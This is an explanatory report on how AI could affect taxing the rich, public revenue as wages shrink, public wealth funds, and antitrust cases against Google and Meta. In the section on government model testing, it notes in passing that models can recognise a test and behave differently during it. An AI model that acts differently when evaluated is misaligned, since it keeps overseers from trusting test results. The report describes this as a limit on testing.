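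The models were good at following working schemes but often failed to notice when a scheme was broken. Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered one step in each of 36 schemes so that the scheme could not work, and the three strongest models still called between 12 and 20 of them viable. Yet an older model, OpenAI's o1-preview, invented what seems to be a new scheme that works. Human specialists who can do this often charge over $1,000 an hour. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so inventing tax schemes is probably cheaper and more reliable now.

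It is hard to say whether AI would help tax authorities or the advisers of the rich more. A government that finds a loophole can close it for everyone, and it can look for patterns across millions of returns that advisers can't see. But closing a loophole may take a new regulation or an act of Congress, and by then the advisers' AI may have found several more. Low audit rates also favour the taxpayer, because a scheme that would lose in court still saves money if the IRS never examines it. AI could produce such schemes faster than a shrinking IRS staff can examine them.

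AI also makes it easy for taxpayers to document a plausible business purpose for every transaction. Slack-Jorgensen's *IRS Expands AI-Driven Enforcement While Adding New Taxpayer Relief* reports that tax specialists at the accounting firm PwC say examiners increasingly ask for such documents, written at the time of the transaction. Examiners would then need evidence that is harder to fabricate, such as records from banks and trading partners.

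### What the rich do not owe

Even perfect enforcement with AI would miss much of the wealth at the top, because the law does not tax it. Suppose a founder's shares rise from $10 billion to $15 billion in a year. She sells none of them and borrows $50 million against them to live on. American law treats neither the gain nor the loan as income, so she could owe almost no income tax on her $5 billion gain. If she keeps the shares until she dies, her heirs can sell them without paying income tax on any growth in their value during her lifetime. The estate tax may still apply, but trusts can reduce it.

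In 2021, the news organisation ProPublica used leaked IRS records to show that the 25 richest Americans had become $401 billion richer between 2014 and 2018 and had paid $13.6 billion in federal income tax, or 3.4% of the increase. ProPublica did not accuse them of evasion. A better audit model would not have changed the 3.4% figure much, although a law that taxed gains before people sell their assets would have. AI might make such a law easier to administer by estimating the value of private companies every year, but a legislature would have to pass it first.

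Better enforcement would also raise a limited amount. Collecting all of the $696 billion that Americans fail to pay in taxes would bring in a little over 2% of GDP, and people who are not rich owe a good part of it. If automation moved 20% of national income from workers to owners, much of the owners' gain could come as rising share prices, which are not taxed until the owner sells. Tax authorities with excellent AI would then be enforcing rules that cover a shrinking part of the richest people's gains, unless legislatures changed what they tax.

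## What could governments tax or own if wages shrink?

Most governments depend heavily on taxing work. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Payroll taxes bring in 36% of the total and individual income tax 49%, and only about a fifth of that income tax comes from business and investment. In the UK, income tax and National Insurance, a tax on earnings, provide a little over 40% of public revenue. Value-added tax (VAT), which shoppers pay on most purchases, provides about 15%. VAT also depends partly on wages, because most people buy things with what they earn.

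Suppose US federal revenue is 17% of GDP and workers receive 60% of GDP. If three quarters of the revenue comes from labour, the government collects about 21 cents from each dollar of labour income and 11 cents from each dollar of other income. If automation then moves 20% of GDP from workers to owners and both rates stay the same, revenue falls to about 15% of GDP, just as more people need support.

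Higher taxes on wages would not fill this gap for long, as Korinek and Lockwood show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. People work less as the tax on their pay rises, so beyond some rate the government collects less. At that rate, revenue R as a share of output Y is:

R/Y = (1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when tax takes more of their pay. With ε = 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

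| Capital share | Wage tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |

All levels of American government collect about 25% of GDP. If capital's share of income were 70%, leaving 30% for wages, even an 87% tax on wages would barely raise that much. Output might grow so much that revenue still rises in dollars, but it would be a shrinking share of the economy.

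### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes for two stages of automation. In what they call the post-labour economy, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the machines make. Governments should then rely mainly on taxing consumption. (Korinek has an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

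A 25% consumption tax adds $25 to a $100 purchase, so a fifth of what the buyer spends goes to the government. The rate is the same whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. A tax on income from capital does discourage saving. An investment of $100 at 5% grows to $432 in thirty years. If the government takes 40% of the return every year, it grows to $243, which is 44% less.

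Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all current American taxes. Poor households would pay a larger share of their income than rich ones, because they spend nearly everything they receive. The government could more than make up for this by giving everyone an equal payment from the revenue. At high rates, more people would buy on the black market or do things themselves instead of paying someone else. Korinek and Lockwood therefore suggest taxing digital services, which are easy to monitor, more heavily than goods that people can trade secretly.

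A consumption tax can fund a government while doing little to limit concentrated economic power. If a founder gains $5 billion in a year and spends $50 million, including tax, a 25% tax collects $10 million, or 0.2% of her gain. Buying a newspaper or a rival company counts as investment, so she would pay no tax on the purchases that give her the most influence. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax would be efficient in a fully automated economy, but point out that ownership could still become completely concentrated. They therefore prefer a progressive tax on capital, even though it would slow growth.

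### Taxing capital income and wealth

Owners pay a capital income tax on their profits, dividends and interest. They can avoid it by keeping shares that rise in value or by reporting profits in a country with lower rates. In the post-labour economy, Korinek and Lockwood would use this tax only to supplement consumption taxes once those have reached their practical limits.

An annual wealth tax also reaches gains on assets that owners have not yet sold. A 2% tax takes 40% of the return from an asset that earns 5% a year, but only 10% of the return from one that earns 20%, so owners whose fortunes are growing fastest lose the smallest share of their returns. Owners can avoid the tax by moving abroad, hiding assets or understating the value of private companies.

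In theory, a one-off tax on existing wealth does the least economic harm, because people can't undo their past saving to avoid it. But this works only if the tax is a surprise and owners believe it will never be repeated. Korinek and Lockwood set the option aside because governments can't easily convince owners of that, and because owners could fairly call the tax expropriation.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes for their later stage, the AGI-centred economy. AI companies then put most of what they produce into more data centres, power plants and AI, so little of it reaches human consumers and a sales tax would miss most of the economy. They compare taxing this capital to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4% a year. Under other standard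 assumptions, with AI capital earning 20% a year, it is about 11%. Because the tax applies to nearly all capital, it is in effect a wealth tax.

This stage could arrive even if AI systems own nothing. A few human owners who already have all they want to consume could reinvest the rest, and the largest fortunes today work somewhat like this. The argument for taxing capital directly may therefore apply sooner than the name of the stage suggests. But the tax rate in the model is meant to maximise what people can consume over time, not to limit anyone's power. If AI capital earns 20% a year and the government takes 4% of the capital, it still grows by about 15% a year under the same owners.

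### Inheritance, land and monopoly profits

Trammell and Patel think that inheritance taxes would discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. People seem to care less about what they leave their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is money they saved for years they did not live to see. The government could tax large inheritances and add to small ones, starting with a payment to every newborn. Families can avoid the tax with trusts that pass wealth down for generations. The tax also collects nothing until somebody dies, so longer lives would delay the revenue.

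A land tax is harder to avoid. Landowners cannot move their land abroad, and the tax does not reduce the amount of land. But it cannot raise more than the land earns, because if an acre can earn at most $1,000 a year in rent, nobody will want to own it once the annual tax exceeds $1,000. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of world income, although valuable city sites would add to this. Officials also have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system, or the tax will discourage owners from making such improvements.

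Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to every kind of economic rent, meaning income above what it takes to get someone to invest. Orbital slots for satellites, radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopolies can all produce rents. If a chip company would have built its factory for a 10% return and earns 50%, the government could tax the other 40 points without stopping the investment. But the company may have taken a large risk that paid off. If governments tax every big success as a rent, fewer people will take such risks.

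### Taxing AI use

A robot tax or a tax on computing hardware makes automation more expensive. Korinek and Lockwood oppose both in the post-labour economy because these taxes would discourage the investment that makes a country richer. They prefer to tax AI services when consumers buy them.

One version is the token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge on the bill. With a 10% tax, a company that charges $1 pays the government 10 cents, and it would probably pass on at least some of that cost to customers. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, so an AI company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centres. Countries without their own AI companies would also get revenue.

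AI companies could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues would make cloud providers, which run many of the models, check the numbers in three steps:

1. The provider compares the company's reported tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. As a last resort, auditors get access to the model's internal workings.

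Irwin and colleagues say that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two steps, so governments would have to start with the most intrusive step. A company could also download an open model and run it on its own computers, so there would be no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such users.

A tax set as a percentage of the bill may not require counting tokens, since, like an ordinary sales tax, it needs only an accurate bill. A fixed charge per token would need the audits, but would keep its value better as AI became cheaper. Either way, the tax exempts business use, so a student using a chatbot would pay it but an airline that replaced its call centre with AI would not. The exemption protects investment, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, but it means the tax gives employers no reason to keep their workers.

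The revenue would also be small at first. A 10% token tax would need about $3 trillion in sales to consumers to raise 1% of US GDP, or roughly $300 billion. A general consumption tax would raise more because it also covers the cars, meals and holidays that companies produce with AI.

### Easier in principle, harder in practice

Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution becomes easier because governments no longer need to reward hard work. Economists usually treat the effect on work as the main limit on how high taxes can go. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, a government could in theory raise its consumption tax until everybody consumed almost the same amount.

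However, saving would matter more than it does now. In today's richest economies, long-run growth comes mainly from better technology. In a fully automated economy, machines can build more machines, so growth depends on how much people reinvest. If a tax cuts growth from 10% a year to 8%, the economy after thirty years is 42% smaller than it would be without the tax.

Capital could also leave faster. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries that have the same tax rate. When one country raises its rate, she makes all her new investments in the other. Trammell and Patel say she would need around a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country if the interest rate is 5% a year, but only one year if it is 100%.

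How long it takes her to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one depends on what she does with her income. Suppose she starts with $1 million in each, reinvests all the income in the low-tax country, and pays no tax on it. If nothing wears out, she has twice as much there when her total reaches $3 million. This takes 8.3 years at a 5% return and about seven months at 100%. After a full year at 100%, she has three times as much there. If she spends the income from the high-tax country instead, the times are about 14 years at 5% and exactly one year at 100%. The example is therefore broadly right, although no single assumption about her income produces both of Trammell and Patel's figures.

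Old machines also wear out, and she can replace them in the other country. If r is her return after depreciation and d is the share of old capital that wears out each year, the time t satisfies 2(1 + r)^t = 3(1 − d)^t.

| Return after depreciation | Old capital lost each year | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 8.3 years |
| 5% | 10% | 2.6 years |
| 5% | 30% | 1 year |
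| 100% | 0% | 7 months |

Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate, data centres could move to another country within a few years even without explosive growth. Investors would also no longer need to find skilled workers in the new country.

Governments can make it harder to avoid tax by moving if they tax the owners of machines where they live, instead of taxing the machines. Owners would then have to move abroad themselves, which most people are less willing to do than move a factory. The United States goes further and taxes its citizens wherever they live. A country can also charge an exit tax on the gains of rich people who leave. But these measures apply only to a country's own residents and citizens, so it would still struggle to tax a foreigner who owned robots there.

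### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational companies with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a company pays only 5% in a tax haven, the haven can raise its tax to 15%. If it does not, the company's home country can collect the missing 10%, and if the home country does not, other countries where the company operates can. A haven therefore gains little by charging less than 15%.

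The United States never adopted the 15% global minimum tax. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax aimed at countries that applied the minimum tax to American companies, but dropped it after the other G7 countries agreed to an exemption. In January 2026 the wider group of countries behind the minimum tax accepted a system that exempts American-owned groups from the top-up taxes other governments charge on profits earned outside their borders. A country can still collect 15% on what American companies earn inside its borders. Because most of the leading AI companies are American, the exemption leaves a large gap in the minimum tax.

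The minimum tax also has a weakness that automation would make worse. Companies can exclude some profit from it, based on their local payroll and the value of their local buildings and machines. The exclusion will eventually be 5% of each, so a $10 billion robot factory could earn $500 million a year without owing any top-up tax. The exclusion was a concession to companies with real operations abroad, but it would also reward tax havens for attracting robots.

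Trammell and Patel expect cooperation on taxing capital to get harder. Large countries can punish today's tax havens because the havens have small economies. A fully automated haven might attract so much capital that its economy outgrew those of the countries trying to punish it. AI could help by quickly detecting when a country breaks an agreement. But the American exemption did not result from poor detection, because everyone knew which companies the rules covered.

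### Owning instead of taxing

A government that owns part of the automated economy receives income from it without having to pass a new tax each year. It can own these assets through a public wealth fund, which holds them on behalf of citizens. Norway's fund, which received its first oil money in 1996, has about $2 trillion, or around $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, mostly on ordinary public services. Alaska's much smaller fund, also built on oil, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state's politicians decide the amount, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

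Both places started with oil that the state already owned or could tax heavily. A government that wants shares in AI companies has to buy them, take them as tax or persuade the owners to give them up. Korinek and Lockwood favor public funds as insurance because a fund gains most if wages collapse. The insurance works best if the government gets its shares early, before their price reflects that possibility.

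In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund for every American citizen. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, as Gardels explains in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Governments and AI companies would work out together where the money would come from. OpenAI's ideas also include higher capital gains taxes for top earners, according to The Decoder. OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

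OpenAI has a strong interest in how governments respond to AI. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called the company "the most interested party" in an interview for Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), but thought its paper deserved serious attention. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper cover for "regulatory nihilism", because changes this large need political work that OpenAI was not offering to do. OpenAI's president was the biggest donor to a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, noted that the company was also under pressure from a coming share sale. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want a public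 stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. These interests are a reason not to let the companies write a fund's terms, though they don't make a fund a bad idea.

The proposals differ greatly in size. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that large companies give a fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund never sold any, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28. In July 2026 he suggested a much smaller plan, in which leading AI companies would give a US fund 5% of their equity, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Senator Sanders's bill would take 50% of the equity at once from AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill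 as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American over $1,000. A fund with a 5% stake in the same companies would be worth about $700 billion and, at the same payout rate, would give each American about $100 a year. Neither payment would replace a wage unless the companies grew enormously. Fast-growing companies often reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments.

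### Dividends and votes

An ordinary share usually gives its owner the right to part of any profit the company pays out and the right to vote on who runs the company. Companies can separate these rights by issuing shares that carry no votes or ten votes each. A public fund could therefore receive half of an AI company's dividends while the founder still made every decision. This would make citizens richer without making economic power any less concentrated.

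Norway's fund can vote as a shareholder, but it deliberately keeps its stakes small. In November 2025 it owned about 1% of Tesla and voted against a pay package that could give Elon Musk shares worth up to $1 trillion, but over 75% of the votes cast were in favour.

Sanders wants the public to have control as well as income. Under his bill, a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought would harm the public. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he also calls for the government to have equal representation in each company. These powers would be a real check on the owners, but they would also give a few officials great influence over the most important companies in the economy. The public's control would therefore depend on how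 independent the commission was.

Governments could avoid concentrating shareholder votes by giving shares directly to citizens, which Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital. But people who needed money would be tempted to sell, and most small shareholders never vote, so ownership and control could become concentrated again unless the law limited sales and helped people vote together.

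### Attempts in France and California

The French economist Gabriel Zucman proposed that anyone with more than €100 million should pay at least 2% of their wealth in total tax each year. The tax would have applied to about 1,800 households, and he expected it to raise around €20 billion. People who left France would have kept paying for five years. The lower house of parliament passed a bill in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it in June. The lower house considered the tax again in that autumn's budget debate and rejected it on 31 October by 228 votes to 172.

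Much of the French argument was about how to tax shares in companies whose value exists only on paper. The founders of Mistral, the country's best-known AI company, owned valuable shares but lacked the cash to pay 2% of their value every year. Zucman replied that they could pay in shares. AI could help tax authorities estimate what private companies are worth, though owners would use it to argue for lower figures. Payment in shares largely avoids this dispute, because a founder hands over 2% of her shares whatever they are worth. Officials would need a valuation only to decide who was above the €100 million threshold.

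California's Proposition 40, which voters rejected, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on most of the wealth of the state's billionaires, including their stakes in companies, according to Kaplow's *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats* (2026). To stop billionaires from avoiding the tax by moving, it would have covered any who lived in the state at the start of 2026. In *Billionaire Tax Explained*, the California Budget Center expected a court challenge to that rule and warned that the state could lose future income tax if billionaires left for good. According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, all of California's income tax filers, at least 19 million people, would have had to declare whether they were worth over $1 billion. AI could check such declarations against other records and look for signs that someone who claimed to have left still lived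 in the state.

California voters rejected the wealth tax in November 2026. Billionaires had spent $378 million to defeat it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (2026). The spending made financial sense for them, because one person with $10 billion would have owed $500 million, more than the billionaires spent together. This fits Dorr and Shin's finding that rich elites can block taxes when they have the resources. But the money may not have decided the result, since the proposal also divided Democrats and many people feared that billionaires would leave.

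At the same election, Californians did approve a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). But they also passed Proposition 42, which billionaires had put on the ballot to counter Proposition 40's wealth tax, as Lookout's *Election 2026* reports. It will make a similar tax much harder to enact, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The healthcare union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028. Better valuations and monitoring would make the tax easier to collect, but voters would first have to approve it over the opposition of the people who would pay it.

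## Could AI help regulators keep up with dominant firms?

Competition authorities can use existing laws to act against a dominant company, without a new tax or a referendum. But they have to prove their case in court, which takes years. The case against Standard Oil took less than five years from the charges to the break-up. The US government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and six years later the case was still on appeal.

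### The case against Google

Google handled about 90% of American searches. It paid phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers to make its search engine the default. A search engine improves by recording which links people click, so rivals without access to users could not catch up. The nine-week trial began in September 2023. According to the Department of Justice, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in a 277-page opinion in August 2024 that Google had broken the law to keep its monopoly.

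The government then asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), he refused in September 2025 because the government had not shown that milder remedies would fail and because Google had kept its monopoly partly by lawful means, such as having the best search results. He also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

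Instead, he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results and advertisements. Google may still pay to be the default as long as the contract is not exclusive and lasts no more than a year. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, expects this part to change little, because the court itself accepted that no rival could outbid Google. He has more hope for the data sharing. (A competitor of Google helped pay for the research behind his article.)

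Mehta's final judgment came in December 2025, but the government then ran short of people to enforce it. The order depends on a Technical Committee of five experts. Google wanted the committee's members to work part time and earn about as much as expert witnesses, PYMNTS reports. In April 2026, the government's lead lawyers on its two cases against Google left or announced their departure on the same day (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ's Lead Google Attys Both Leave Agency Same Day*). In July, the committee was still having trouble hiring staff (May, 2026, *Google antitrust remedy committee struggling to staff up, US judge says*).

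Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling, and the government wants the court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

In September 2026 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, although she too had found that Google held an illegal monopoly. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both remedies are too weak for the offences. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government. American enforcers have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, including the Meta case, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close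 Call'*.

### How Meta's market changed before the ruling

In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta, then called Facebook, of illegally keeping a monopoly in personal social networking, partly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC on 18 November 2025. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the FTC had to prove Meta still held a monopoly, regardless of its power when it bought the two companies.

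By then people spent much of their time on Meta's apps watching AI-recommended short videos, as they did on TikTok and YouTube, so Boasberg counted those two as competitors. According to Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*, he wrote that social networking apps "may have been a market unto themselves" when the FTC sued but no longer were.

The FTC may have lost its case because of the delay. A faster case could also have failed, since Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 and warned the following year that the FTC might struggle to prove the second. The FTC was still trying to revive the case in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

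AI also changed the Google case while it was under way. No witness at the first trial described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* reports that Judge Mehta complained of having to "gaze into a crystal ball". If AI makes markets change faster while court cases take as long as before, judges will more often rule on markets that have already changed.

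### Which steps could AI shorten?

| Stage of the Google search case | Dates | Where AI could save time |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit to trial | October 2020 to September 2023 | Reading documents and analysing markets |
| Trial and ruling | September 2023 to August 2024 | Very little, since the judge must hear witnesses and reach a decision |
| Choice of remedy | August 2024 to December 2025 | Predicting the effects of each remedy |
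| Appeals | 2026 onwards | Drafting arguments, but not the court's schedule |
| Enforcement | 2026 onwards | Checking the data that Google shares |

The lawsuit took about 62 months to reach a final judgment, including 35 months before the trial began. If AI had halved that pretrial period, the judgment would have come about a year and a half earlier. The actual time saved would probably be smaller, because part of those 35 months was spent waiting for the court.

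**Finding collusion.** Authorities already use statistical tests called screens to look for signs of bid rigging, in which companies secretly agree who will win a contract. Suppose four builders compete honestly for a road and bid $1.00, $1.08, $1.16 and $1.28 million. The standard deviation of the bids is about 10% of their average. If the same builders collude, the chosen winner might bid $1.20 million while the others bid $1.26, $1.27 and $1.27 million. The standard deviation is now less than 3% of the average, and the gap between the two lowest bids is much larger than the gaps between the losing bids. Screens look for patterns like these.

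Switzerland's competition commission screened road-building contracts for signs of bid rigging without having received a complaint or a tip, and the results pointed to a group of local firms. The commission opened an investigation in 2013 and punished the firms in 2016, so the case took three more years even after a successful screen. The economists Martin Huber and David Imhof later combined such screens with machine learning, and their model correctly classified more than 80% of Swiss tenders as rigged or honest. But accuracy fell substantially when Huber, Imhof and Rieko Ishii trained models on tenders from either Switzerland or Japan and tested them on tenders from the other country.

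A bid-rigging screen that is 80% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. If 500 of 10,000 tenders are rigged and the screen correctly classifies 80% of both the rigged and the honest ones, it flags 400 rigged tenders and 1,900 honest ones, so only about one in six flagged tenders would involve collusion. Screens also work best in markets with many similar contracts. They would have been little use against Google, because the companies that signed its contracts knew what was in them and the dispute was over whether the contracts were legal.

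**Reading documents.** According to Sharma, Mehta said in April 2026 that the volume of evidence had been the biggest challenge in the case. Lawyers have used machine learning to sort documents for more than a decade. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that software-assisted review, in which people read only about 2% of the documents, could be more accurate than having people read them all. Current language models can also summarise documents and connect them across millions of pages. Lawyers still have to check the results, since courts have fined some for citing cases that AI had invented.

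**Modelling mergers.** When two rivals merge, the new company has more reason to raise the price of one product, because some of the customers who leave will switch to its other product. Economists estimate this incentive with an index that multiplies the share of departing customers who would switch by the profit margin on the other product. If the products have the same price, a 20% share and a 50% margin give an index of 10%. AI could estimate the share from millions of purchases. Speed matters because American authorities usually have only 30 days for their initial review of a merger.

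The calculation would not have helped much when Facebook (now Meta) bought Instagram in 2012, because Instagram had 13 employees, no revenue and no price that Facebook could raise. The FTC allowed the purchase. A better model would have had to predict how people would use their phones ten years later.

### What judges would still decide

AI could give judges better evidence, though it cannot change the legal standard that defeated the Meta case or make a judge order a break-up. Mehta wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that once the government has proved a violation, courts should resolve doubts about the remedy in its favour. But he would not order a remedy without facts to support it, and he refused to make Google share certain advertising data because the government had not shown how this would increase competition. A good simulation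 might have provided that evidence, although Google would have presented one of its own.

Cheaper monitoring could also allow stricter remedies. The US Supreme Court said in 2004 that a court should not make a company deal with its rivals if the court cannot "adequately and reasonably supervise" the arrangement. AI could constantly check whether Google delivers its data on time and gives competitors results as good as those its own users get. A judge might then order arrangements that are now too complicated to oversee.

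The committee would still need access. Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Technical Committee*, studied a similar committee that oversaw Microsoft after its antitrust case two decades ago. They think it succeeded largely because its experts worked in Microsoft's offices, interviewed employees, read source code and tested products. They warn that Google has reasons to comply formally with the order while making the data it shares less useful. Some contributors to the paper work for companies that compete with Google or might benefit from the order, including DuckDuckGo. But their point about access also applies to AI, because even an excellent model cannot examine code it never receives.

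### Testing models to learn what companies have

Governments can also learn about AI companies by testing their models. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models from leading companies, sometimes before release. In November 2024 they published the results of a joint test of an Anthropic model. The testers set it tasks in biology, hacking and software development and compared its performance with that of earlier models.

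Such tests look mainly for dangers, but they also show how much skilled work a model can do, which could give a government early warning of a company's growing economic power. They do not reveal the company's customers, contract terms or computing costs, so regulators need the power to demand internal documents. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

The British and American programmes have relied on voluntary agreements, so a company can decide which models to submit and when. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information and evaluate powerful models itself, but it mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A 2025 California law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. However, a company's own summary is much weaker evidence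 than a test by government staff.

### The AI adoption gap

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (April 2025), Forethought researcher Lizka Vaintrob argued that governments' lag behind companies in using advanced AI threatens democratic oversight. Companies that adopt AI quickly could gain money and political influence, while slower agencies would understand less and less of what those companies were doing. She also worried about a gap between agencies, because one with much better AI could take over responsibilities from the others.

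Vaintrob's evidence came partly from job advertisements. Private employers' listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the difference was growing. In surveys, public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. She blamed old computer systems, complicated purchasing rules, scarce technical staff and managers who gain little from taking risks. These figures show that the government was slower to adopt AI, but they do not measure whether this made it worse at regulating.

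Vaintrob expected the gap to widen even if the government stayed the same number of months behind. In relative terms, this happens only if progress speeds up. If AI capability doubles every year, a government that is always a year behind always has half the companies' capability, although the absolute difference doubles each year. If capability starts doubling every six months, the same lag leaves the government with a quarter.

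She also warned that a government that waits for a crisis may buy AI systems in a hurry, skip tests and have too few experts to notice when a system serves someone else's agenda. She recommended adopting AI steadily, hiring technical staff and preparing emergency teams of experts in case agencies have to move suddenly.

One reader objected that the government lacks the will to regulate AI more than the competence. Officials who depend on AI might be even less willing to restrict the companies that supply it. The reader also pointed out that Vaintrob had no evidence that gradual adoption is safer, and that a more effective government does not always act in its citizens' interests. Vaintrob replied that regulation needs both competence and will, and that having almost no effective government would be worse. She admitted that dependence on suppliers worried her, but thought agencies with no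 expertise of their own would be worse.

The Google case fits neither diagnosis very well. The first Trump administration filed the lawsuit, the Biden administration took it to trial and the second Trump administration sought the remedies. The government had enough will to keep going and enough skill to prove the monopoly, yet a judge refused to break up the company.

Brookings published newer figures on federal AI in April 2026:

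| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI that agencies reported | 710 | about 2,100 | over 3,600 |
| Average for each large agency | – | 114 | 211 |
| Average for each midsize agency | – | 32 | 48 |
| Average for each small agency | – | 4 | 5 |

This is fast growth, but nearly 60% of the uses with known status were still pilots or not yet in operation. The totals are imprecise because some agencies counted ordinary statistical software and the Defense Department does not have to report. Contractors had worked on 72% of the fully operational systems for which agencies reported a developer. The government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. So agencies are trying more AI without hiring many people who could judge whether it works.

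Vaintrob's warning about haste also has some support. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation, which form the main basis for important decisions, lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing their risks. Brookings mentions earlier failures in the Netherlands and Australia. In the Dutch case, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned in 2021.

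### Would equal tools mean equal strength?

Suppose regulators get the same AI as the companies they regulate. Economists often model a contest by assuming each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the government puts in 1 unit of legal work and the company puts in 3, the government wins 25% of the time. If AI makes both sides ten times as productive, the figures become 10 and 30, and the government still wins 25% of the time.

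The model's predictions are too pessimistic for some kinds of work. If a company's lawyers can already read every relevant document and the government's can read only a tenth, AI that lets both read everything removes the company's advantage. Extra effort is also of limited use in court, because the judge decides how long a trial lasts. Equally capable AI should therefore help regulators most with large but finite tasks, such as reading evidence.

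AI would help regulators less where a company can keep adding to their work. The company can use AI to write more motions, commission more economic studies and find a technical objection to every proposed remedy. A large company also has far more to spend than its regulators. Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021, more than a hundred times the Justice Department's 2024 antitrust budget of $233 million.

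Companies can also use AI to leave less evidence. Google told employees to avoid phrases such as "market share" and set many of their chats to delete after a day. An AI assistant could suggest less incriminating wording before an employee sends a message. It could also help honest companies obey the law by spotting an illegal contract before anyone signs it, and regulators would find it hard to tell the two uses apart from outside.

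A regulator and a company that own the same model may also have unequal computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies' share of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. A company with more computing power can run thousands of copies of a model or let each copy work on a problem for longer.

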